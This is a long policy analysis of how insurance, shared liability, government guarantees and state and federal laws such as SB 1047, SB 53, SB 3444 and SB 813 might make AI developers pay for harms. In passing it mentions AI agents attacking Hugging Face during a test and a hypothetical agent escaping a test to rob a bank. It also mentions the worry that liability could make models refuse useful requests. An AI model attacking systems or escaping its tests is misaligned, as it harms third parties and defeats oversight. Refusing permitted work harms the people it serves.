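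Cyber insurers usually assessed customers with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say that it used encryption or multi-factor authentication even if it had set them up badly. Insurers could have inspected its systems more thoroughly, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process, and a demanding insurer risked losing business to a less demanding one. Because the questionnaires revealed so little, insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. In the earlier example, a developer whose premium depended on revenue would pay $120 million with or without the monitoring system, so insurance would give it no reason to buy the system.

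Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The higher prices helped insurers recover their losses, but a well-protected company could not count on paying less than a poorly protected one.

Insurers lost some of the evidence from these claims about which precautions worked, which they needed to prevent further attacks. They often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came up in a lawsuit.

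Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could do better with some AI risks, such as self-driving car accidents, which are visible and frequent enough to count. They are much less hopeful about agents that transfer money to the wrong account or write malicious software, and about models that help someone carry out a biological attack.

### Trout's reply

Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026. He accepts much of their historical account but says cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on questionnaires, and they get information from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They have also agreed on some basic precautions that every customer should take, including multi-factor authentication. Trout gives no figures for how many attacks this has prevented.

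Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. His longer study reports that claims came to 32.4% of premiums in 2017, a year with two enormous cyberattacks. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic and the sudden shift to working from home. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims from 2019, before the pandemic began, so the pandemic cannot fully explain the losses. More importantly, these figures show that insurers made money, which they could have done without making any customer safer.

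Trout has a better answer to the complaint about revenue. Even a crude premium rises when a company does more business, so it discourages companies from expanding too fast, although it doesn't reward them for being careful. This could matter because AI companies are racing to release new models. But revenue would be a poor guide to some of the worst risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that earned OpenAI no revenue. A premium based on the number and size of a developer's training runs and tests would have reflected the danger better.

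Insurers can also test AI models cheaply before anything goes wrong, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout argues that insurers priced even reactors well. A 1981 study used nuclear insurance premiums to estimate that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure, which is good evidence that insurers can take a rare disaster more seriously than official experts do. However, insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain, so the premiums may have reflected caution as well as an accurate forecast.

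Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers need better information than the market will produce by itself. Both sides support laws that make AI companies report their safeguards and incidents, since insurers cannot learn from accidents they never hear about.

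## How much loss insurers, industry pools and governments can carry

A law requiring a developer to buy $2 billion of cover can work only if somebody is willing to sell it. The developer, its rivals, taxpayers or the victims have to bear any loss beyond the insurance. The table below shows who would pay for a single AI-caused loss at increasing sizes. It assumes a court holds one developer liable for all of it, and that the developer has $300 million of insurance and $200 billion of its own. The last column adapts the American system for nuclear accidents, with $500 million of insurance, $19.5 billion from all the developers together, and a government guarantee above that.

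| Loss | Who pays today | Who would pay under a nuclear-style system |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | The insurer | The insurer |
| $10 billion | The insurer pays $300 million and the developer $9.7 billion | The insurer pays $500 million and all the developers share $9.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | The insurer pays $300 million, the developer pays $200 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear almost $800 billion | The insurer pays $500 million, the developers share $19.5 billion, and the government pays $980 billion |
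| Human extinction | Nobody | Nobody |

Victims of the $1 trillion disaster would be far better off under the nuclear-style system. But the developer that caused it would pay only a share of $19.5 billion, whereas today it would lose everything it has.

### What insurers sold in late 2026

The $300 million figure is realistic. OpenAI reportedly had up to that much cover for new kinds of AI risk in October 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, based on research sponsored by Fathom. Cover of $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the company agreed to pay from its own funds.

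Policies written specifically for AI are smaller still. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the same article that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) expects businesses that use AI agents to be able to buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers pool their data on incidents and agree on standards. It also estimates that private insurers could survive a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. The industry could therefore carry the $10 billion loss in the table, but that is far more than it has agreed to carry for any AI developer.

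Insurers are preparing to remove AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms. CG 40 47 excludes claims for bodily injury and for advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only claims for advertising injury. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

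An insurer with permission to exclude AI may not use that permission. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, and these may well pay claims. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. They may be right about claims such as defamation by a chatbot. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, so it is a precedent of little help to a developer that needs $10 billion of cover now.

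The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI and the people those businesses injure. Suppose a small clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. If the clinic's policy excludes AI and the clinic has little money, the patient will have to pursue the company that developed the model. The clinic cannot expect much help from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months.

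One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a patient sued a clinic and blamed its chatbot, the clinic could then lose its cover for the claim, even if the chatbot had done nothing wrong. Her lawyer would have good reason to leave AI out of the lawsuit so that the insurer would still pay, and the court would then learn nothing about the chatbot's role.

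### One failure and thousands of claims

Insurers can cover many houses against fire because the houses rarely all burn at once. AI failures may cause losses at many businesses at the same time, because thousands of them rely on the same few models. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will usually pay between $80 million and $120 million, and hardly ever more than $140 million. Now suppose every business uses the same AI model, and all of them have a claim if the model fails and none do if it works. If the model has a 1% chance of failing each year, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it will pay nothing in most years and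 $10 billion in any year the model fails.

Correlated losses like these make insurance much more expensive. The insurer now needs $10 billion available at all times. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, holding it costs $1 billion a year, or $100,000 for each business. The expected claims are only $10,000 for each business, so most would rather go without cover.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Ordinary software already failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

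Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an underlying model until they can manage the risk. This keeps insurers solvent but leaves the 10,000 businesses uninsured against the one event that would hurt them all. If they could sue the developer instead, its $300 million policy would cover 3% of their losses.

Investors outside the insurance industry could carry part of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds. These pay high interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is held in a trust from the start, which ensures it is available but makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also have to judge how dangerous a developer's models were, and they know even less about that than insurers do.

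### How nuclear operators share a loss

In the 1950s, private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power plants at a price electricity companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended through 2065.

A nuclear plant's insurer pays first. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers each site for up to $500 million over the site's lifetime.

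The owners of all the country's large reactors then have to contribute up to $158.0 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors, that raises up to $15 billion. Owners pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens, and they can then pay in annual instalments. The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* describes a possible 5% surcharge, which would add about $750 million.

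The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these layers, roughly $16.3 billion, which leaves about $3.7 billion of the harm uncovered. Congress has promised to "thoroughly review" any such accident and take action to compensate the public fully, but it has not set the money aside, so payment would depend on a later decision by Congress.

Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and no American accident has reached the second layer. But the cap is low for a major nuclear disaster. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for Fukushima at 7.9 trillion yen, nearly $70 billion at the time.

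The operator at fault owes the same $158 million per reactor as every other operator. It also loses a reactor worth billions of dollars, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. An AI developer might lose much less, because if its model helped somebody start an epidemic, the developer would still have the model and might be able to keep selling it.

Other differences between nuclear power and AI make the system hard to copy. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the $15 billion that the operators of 95 reactors can provide. CSIS adds that regulators know where every reactor is and can easily tell when one has had an accident, while a faulty AI model might cause losses in thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

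### Trout's capped liability for AI disasters

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear liability system to frontier AI developers. A developer would be liable for any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. Liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, and developers would have to insure against it.

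Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer, even if another company contributed to the disaster. Suppose a security firm removes a hacking agent's restrictions and a customer uses the agent to shut down a power grid. The victims could sue the developer but not the firm. Exclusive liability makes better use of scarce insurance, because otherwise the developer, the firm and their cloud provider might all buy cover for the same disaster. But it also makes the firm less careful, unless the developer can later recover the money from the firm. Trout and colleagues say that such laws generally allow this.

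Trout argues for capping liability because bankruptcy already limits it. If the law set the cap well above a developer's assets and required insurance, the developer would pay for more of the harm than it does now. He thinks a cap much higher than $200 billion would probably just make developers do less, without making them more careful.

Sometimes, however, doing less is the right response. Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion, has no other benefits, and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so nobody should release the model. With liability capped at $200 billion, the developer expects to pay $2 billion and releases it.

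The cap is also much higher than any likely insurance coverage. If private insurers can carry about $20 billion, the developer or someone else would have to pay up to $180 billion.

### Whether developers would police one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would owe the remainder. The riskiest would pay the most, under a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Friedman, who was a law student when he wrote the proposal, expects this shared liability to make developers watch one another closely.

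Suppose five developers have $200 billion each, and one of them has a 1% chance a year of causing $400 billion of harm. If the disaster happened, that developer would lose all its money and its four rivals would pay $50 billion each. Each rival therefore expects to lose $500 million a year. If a team of inspectors could halve the risk for $400 million a year, the rivals would save $1 billion a year between them. None would hire the team alone, because each would save only $250 million, but the four should be able to agree to pay $100 million each.

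Nuclear operators police one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares advice. Trout describes a company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

It is less clear that shared liability led reactor operators to found INPO. Congress introduced the charge on every reactor in 1975, but operators didn't found INPO until 1979, and the charge was then just $5 million per reactor. They were probably more afraid that another meltdown would turn the public against all nuclear power. A $50 billion charge would certainly concern an AI developer, but the nuclear record doesn't show that shared liability works by itself.

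AI developers would also find it harder to police each other because they compete more directly. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost little by letting a neighbouring company see how they ran a plant. An inspector from OpenAI might learn Anthropic's secrets, and if OpenAI then asked Anthropic to delay a model for safety reasons, nobody could be sure of its motive. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but this would also make it easier for developers to collude against their customers. An inspectorate with its own staff, like INPO, would at least help protect developers' secrets.

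Shared liability also does little to change a developer's behavior unless its rivals put pressure on it. In Friedman's simplest version, rivals pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money. That developer loses as much as it would today, which avoids moral hazard but gives it no new reason to make its models safer. The formula that sets each developer's share doesn't help much either, because better containment wouldn't change a developer's computing power, model size or revenue.

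Friedman considers having the rivals pay before the developer at fault runs out of money, in case that developer is close to an important safety breakthrough and shouldn't go bankrupt. If the developer in the example had to pay only the first $100 billion, it would keep its other $100 billion and have less reason to prevent the disaster. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to reduce this problem.

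In principle, the five developers could barely cover a $1 trillion loss, but in practice they probably couldn't. Investors would likely sell shares in every AI company after a disaster that large, so the responsible developer's rivals would lose much of their wealth too. Friedman also accepts that his proposal would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable.

### The American guarantee for terrorism

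After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Banks often required borrowers to have terrorism cover, so airlines had to ground aircraft and developers had to stop major building projects. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to get insurers to offer the cover again.

The law requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and the government to share the losses from a large attack. Each insurer first pays its losses up to 20% of the premiums it collected the previous year for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. For example, an insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $6 billion in claims would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the other $5 billion, or $2 billion in total. The government would pay $4 billion.

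Insurers and the government together pay no more than $100 billion a year. Weil points out that Congress could choose a higher limit for AI. It would need to do so to cover a loss as large as that from COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate he cites. The $100 billion limit is less than 1% of that.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's guarantee against terrorism losses, although the government can recover some of its costs afterwards through a charge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the guarantee a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The same subsidy could do more damage with AI, because a developer has a lot of control over whether its models cause a disaster, while the owner of an office building can do little about whether terrorists attack it.

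The government also has to decide which events qualify. The Treasury secretary certifies acts of terrorism, but an AI disaster might be harder to identify. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread worldwide and damaged computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, and the $1.4 billion dispute lasted until January 2024. CSIS wants Congress to define the qualifying AI events in advance. It also wants Congress to prepare a guarantee now but wait for better data on incidents before putting it into effect.

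### Charging for the state's guarantee

Trout's proposal for uninsurable risks would make developers pay for the government's guarantee. Any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout responds to the complaint about subsidies by arguing that developers already have a guarantee and pay nothing for it. He reasons that no government could refuse to help the victims of a great disaster or let a vital industry collapse afterwards, whatever it had said beforehand.

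The fee makes developers safer only if it falls when they reduce the risk. Suppose again that a $3 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The table compares what a developer with $200 billion would expect to pay, in damages and fees, under four arrangements. In the last three, the developer pays the first $20 billion of any damages and the government pays the rest.

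| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Free guarantee | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Guarantee with a flat fee of $9.8 billion | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $100 million |
| Guarantee with a fee equal to the government's expected cost | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

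The developer buys the precaution only in the last case. A free guarantee gives it a tenth of the incentive it would have with no guarantee, so the objection about subsidies applies to a system like the terrorism programme. A flat fee might discourage the developer from training the model, but once it has paid, it has no more reason to be careful than under the free guarantee.

Trout criticises the nuclear programme for charging flat fees. The government based them on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. His own plan could have the same fault, because he recommends a fee that depends on the computing power used in training. To avoid this, officials would have to estimate risk separately for developers that used the same computing power but took different precautions.

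He would get the estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Developers would want to understate the risk, so he suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay people for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a type of model has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If 40% of the experts say yes, but on average they predicted that only 25% would, those who said yes earn a bonus. The method relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so each person can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

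Experts can answer honestly and still be wrong. If they estimated both probabilities in the example at a tenth of their true values, the precaution would lower the fee by only $490 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

Still, a government can charge for risks far too large for an insurer to cover, because it can base its fee on the whole loss, not just the part below a policy's limit. It could even charge for the risk of extinction, although Trout notes that governments could not pay for that loss either. The fee would be a tax on the developer's risk and would not insure anyone.

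Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. The government would add to what developers gave, contributing the most to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million from the government, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra.

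## Laws that extend, limit or trade away liability

A legislature can also change developers' incentives by rewriting the liability rules. It can extend liability so that more victims win their cases, limit it so that developers owe little or nothing for some harms, or trade it away by protecting developers who accept outside checks. American lawmakers tried all three between 2024 and 2026.

Suppose customers misuse a developer's model and cause $500 million of harm a year, mostly through fraud and hacking. The developer could buy two safety measures.

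| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for suspicious requests | $50 million | $200 million |
| Checks on customers' identities | $30 million | $100 million |

Both the monitoring and the checks are worth the money to society. But if victims recover only a fifth of their losses, because many of them can't trace the model or prove carelessness, the monitoring saves the developer $40 million and the checks save it $20 million, so the developer buys neither. If a new law raised the share to three-fifths, the savings would be $120 million and $60 million. The developer would then buy both, and the harm would fall to $200 million.

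### Making developers easier to sue

California nearly enacted a broad new law in 2024. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a developer broke this duty and harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Victims would have had no new right to sue, though they could probably have used a violation as evidence of negligence. Courts could also have collected from affiliated companies if a developer had structured itself to avoid paying, for example by using a subsidiary with too few assets to cover damages.

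The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, describes SB 1047 as a minimum standard for AI governance that many people thought too strict.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it. Wiener left out SB 1047's duty of care and claim for damages. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report concentrated on transparency, so a disclosure bill had a much better chance of being signed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly independent audits, but the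 final law does not.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million, which is trivial for a company worth $200 billion. The law may still help victims indirectly, because jurors can compare what a developer did with what it promised in its framework, much as Bowen Wan's parents cite OpenAI's Model Spec. But a developer can reduce its risk of losing such a lawsuit by promising very little.

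California did pass one modest extension of liability in 2025, AB 316. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the warehouse case, the developer could not use that defense, but it could still argue that it had been careful, so the warehouse company would need the same evidence of negligence as before.

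Some lawmakers want to go further, and on 7 October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced as a bill that February, shows one way to do this. It sets out product liability claims against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, so victims would not have to persuade each court that software is a product. A business that substantially changed an AI system would be liable as if it had developed it. A security firm that removed a hacking agent's restrictions, for example, could no longer leave all the product liability to the original developer.

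Ramakrishnan warns that wider liability could also make developers refuse useful requests and publish less about dangers. Refusals would be less of a problem if the law only helped victims prove carelessness.

### Illinois and the billion-dollar threshold

SB 3444 in Illinois would have moved the law in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the text of the bill, says that a frontier developer is not liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also come about in one of two ways:

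- somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help
- the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it

The Illinois bill's definition resembles that of critical harm in California's SB 1047. The California bill required developers to take care to prevent such disasters, while the Illinois bill exempted them from having to pay for the damage.

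To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and at release publish a report on its tests. The protocol would have to describe how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous, and how it secured and monitored the model. But the protocol could be a high-level summary and nobody would have to approve it, so a developer could qualify with an undemanding one. It could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in ability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

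SB 3444, often discussed as a limit on liability, would set that limit at zero for a developer that qualified. Nuclear operators remain liable for billions of dollars under their cap. Trout's argument that bankruptcy already limits liability supports a cap of around $200 billion, but the bill's protection starts at $1 billion.

Ordinary liability works best against large harms that fall between those figures. A precaution that halved a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm would normally save a company worth $200 billion an expected $250 million in liability. If SB 3444 protected the company, the precaution would save it nothing, and it would have a legal reason to take the precaution only if a court might call the omission reckless.

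The threshold can also leave a developer worse off for containing an accident. Suppose a careless developer's agent does $1.2 billion of property damage by itself, and the developer qualifies for protection and so owes nothing. If an emergency shutdown system had limited the damage to $900 million, the developer would owe all $900 million.

The bill's protection also depends on whether a person directed the model. A developer could still be liable if a criminal used its model to carry out a $2 billion cyberattack, since that would involve meaningful human intervention, but could be immune if its own agent launched the same attack without anybody's direction. This is hard to justify, because most arguments for protecting developers concern customers they cannot control.

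OpenAI supported SB 3444. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the company said it wants consistent safety rules across the states and hopes they will shape a national framework. Consistency is a reason for states to require similar protocols, but not to grant immunity. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). The company testified for a rival bill that would require independent audits and incident reports.

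SB 3444 never got a committee vote. The Senate extended the bill's deadline four times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill before it passed. Auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. The audits begin in 2028, and victims cannot sue to enforce the requirement, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Victims could still sue for negligence, and a critical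 audit might help them win.

### Ball's offer to developers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving developers legal protection in return for more demanding checks than SB 3444 required. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined the scheme and met a "heightened standard of care" would be shielded from tort claims for harm caused by customers' misuse. Developers that did not join would remain subject to ordinary liability.

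The protection would cover only some of the harm a model did. If a customer used a certified developer's model to steal from a bank, the bank could not sue the developer in tort. The protection would not apply if the developer's own agent escaped from a test and robbed the bank, because no customer had misused the agent. Ball would also leave civil rights and consumer protection claims in place unless the certifiers took on those subjects. His plan covers software and leaves self-driving cars and robots to existing law.

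Ball's first reason is expertise. He doubts that a central regulator could keep up with frontier AI and wants several specialist bodies to try different standards and ways to check compliance. A certifier could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

Ball also thinks rules written into statutes go out of date too quickly. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many legal definitions of a frontier model depended on the computing power used in initial training. Those definitions did not cover some of the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from later training. He would have the certifier examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, so that a change in training methods would not put a dangerous project outside the rules.

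Finally, with certification, a developer would know in advance what it had to do. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praises an early California version of the idea for this predictability, but warns lawmakers against deciding too soon which rules should exist and who should certify compliance.

Whether the exchange makes the public safer depends largely on how well lawsuits would otherwise work. In the earlier example, a model causes $500 million of misuse a year. If certification required the monitoring but not the identity checks, and we ignore the certifier's fee, the developer would make these choices.

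| Share of losses victims would recover | Choice without certification | Yearly harm | Choice with certification available | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Neither measure | $500 million | Stays out and buys neither | $500 million |
| 20% | Neither measure | $500 million | Joins and buys monitoring | $300 million |
| 60% | Both measures | $200 million | Joins and buys monitoring | $300 million |

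If victims would otherwise recover 5% of their losses, the developer's risk from lawsuits is too small to make protection worth $50 million. At 20%, the developer buys monitoring only because of the offer. At 60%, it would have bought both measures without the offer, but the protection removes its reason to buy the identity checks. On these figures, the exchange helps only if victims would otherwise recover between 10% and 25% of their losses. Even then, victims get nothing from the developer for the harm that remains.

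The last row illustrates one of Weil's objections. Under liability, a developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it saves, but under a shield it gains only from those the certifier requires. A certifier could avoid this problem by also requiring the identity checks. The developer would still join at 20%, since $80 million of precautions would spare it $100 million in damages. Yearly harm would fall to $200 million, and Ball's plan would do as well as highly effective lawsuits, as long as the certifier knew which precautions to require.

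Weil doubts that certifiers would be so demanding, because developers would choose and pay them. If one certifier required both measures and another required only monitoring, the developer could save $30 million by choosing the second. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, but his plan depends on competition between certifiers.

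Supporters want the government to revoke the licence of any certifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess certifiers' technical judgments would have much less need for them. He probably overstates this. Since the Enron scandal, an American oversight board has inspected samples of accounting firms' audits without auditing every company itself. AI certifiers might be supervised with a similarly modest staff. But accountants can be judged against established standards, while nobody yet knows which tests would reveal the worst dangers in a frontier model.

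### How SB 813 lost its shield

Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation and sponsored SB 813 in California. The bill was still before the Assembly when Weil wrote on 29 July 2026 that it had failed. The Assembly passed it on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Newsom signed it on 9 September, but by then it no longer included the protection from lawsuits.

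| Version | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence for certified models, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that the developer had taken due care, which contrary evidence could defeat |
| January 2026 | None specified |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

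The first version was much broader than Ball's proposal. It protected developers, businesses and users, and it covered a model's own failures as well as customers' misuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put vehicles using it on the road anyway. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee also pointed out that a business using certified AI would be better off not looking for dangers, because knowing about them might make its misconduct look intentional.

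Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers, and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise. This is a reason to be wary of relying on competition between certifiers to keep standards high, though it doesn't show that Fathom's proposal was wrong. Some industry groups opposed the bill, as did some consumer groups. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, which undermined the claim that certification would give companies predictable rules.

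The April 2025 compromise gave developers far less protection than the original bill. Someone suing for negligence already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and under the amended bill such evidence could defeat the presumption. Certification might still have influenced a judge in a close case, but would not have replaced the developer's duty to take care. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability rule among the provisions of the January 2026 version, although its section on costs still mentions the old presumption.

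Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs, but developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Courts could already consider that kind of evidence, so the law changes little for victims.

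Developers may pay IVOs at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prevents an IVO from charging extra for a favourable report, but a developer can still choose the IVO most likely to write one, which is the problem Weil identified. Without a shield, however, a lenient report is much less useful to the developer. The victim's lawyer can tell jurors who paid for the report and what the IVO missed, and the jurors can still find the developer negligent.

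Connecticut has kept more of the exchange of legal protection for certification. A law enacted in spring 2026 creates a pilot programme in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Weil says their certification would help companies in court without entirely shielding them. This partial protection should preserve some incentive to take precautions that the certifier did not require, but it also gives developers less reason to join than full protection would.

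Illinois avoids that choice by requiring large developers to undergo outside audits without offering them immunity in return. This weakens the case for limiting victims' right to sue in exchange for audits. Ball could reply that the Illinois audits mainly test whether developers follow their own frameworks, while his certifiers would set a higher standard. A legislature could also require a higher standard, but it would then have to decide who sets it.

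### Whether Congress could override state lawsuits

Tort law is mostly state law, but Congress could override much of it. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. If a doctor relied on a model's mistaken diagnosis, the patient could still sue the doctor but might have no claim against the developer. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim and let states keep stronger protections.

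The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Weil's description of the bill mentions audits and federal oversight but no liability shield. But a federal law can block lawsuits without mentioning them. For example, federal law forbids states to impose their own safety "requirements" on certain medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this barred most tort claims over devices that federal officials had approved, because a verdict against the manufacturer would impose a different requirement. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a federally approved drug, partly because Congress had enacted no such ban for prescription drugs.

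An AI law that barred states from imposing "requirements" on frontier developers could therefore end many negligence claims as well as state safety rules. Developers would gain the most valuable part of Ball's exchange without necessarily having to meet a heightened standard of care. Congress could avoid this by stating that federal audits or approval do not affect anyone's right to sue under state tort law.

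## Stopping a risk before harm: injunctions, risk charges and prior approval

Weil told Filan that any new safety law should explicitly preserve the right to sue. But nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and critics think liability is the wrong tool for that risk. Supporters of liability partly agree.

| Step in the argument | What supporters of liability think of it |
|---|---|
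| Nobody can sue or collect damages after human extinction | Hanson and Weil agree |
| Liability can therefore deter a developer only through payments it expects to make earlier | They agree, which is why both would raise damages for near misses |
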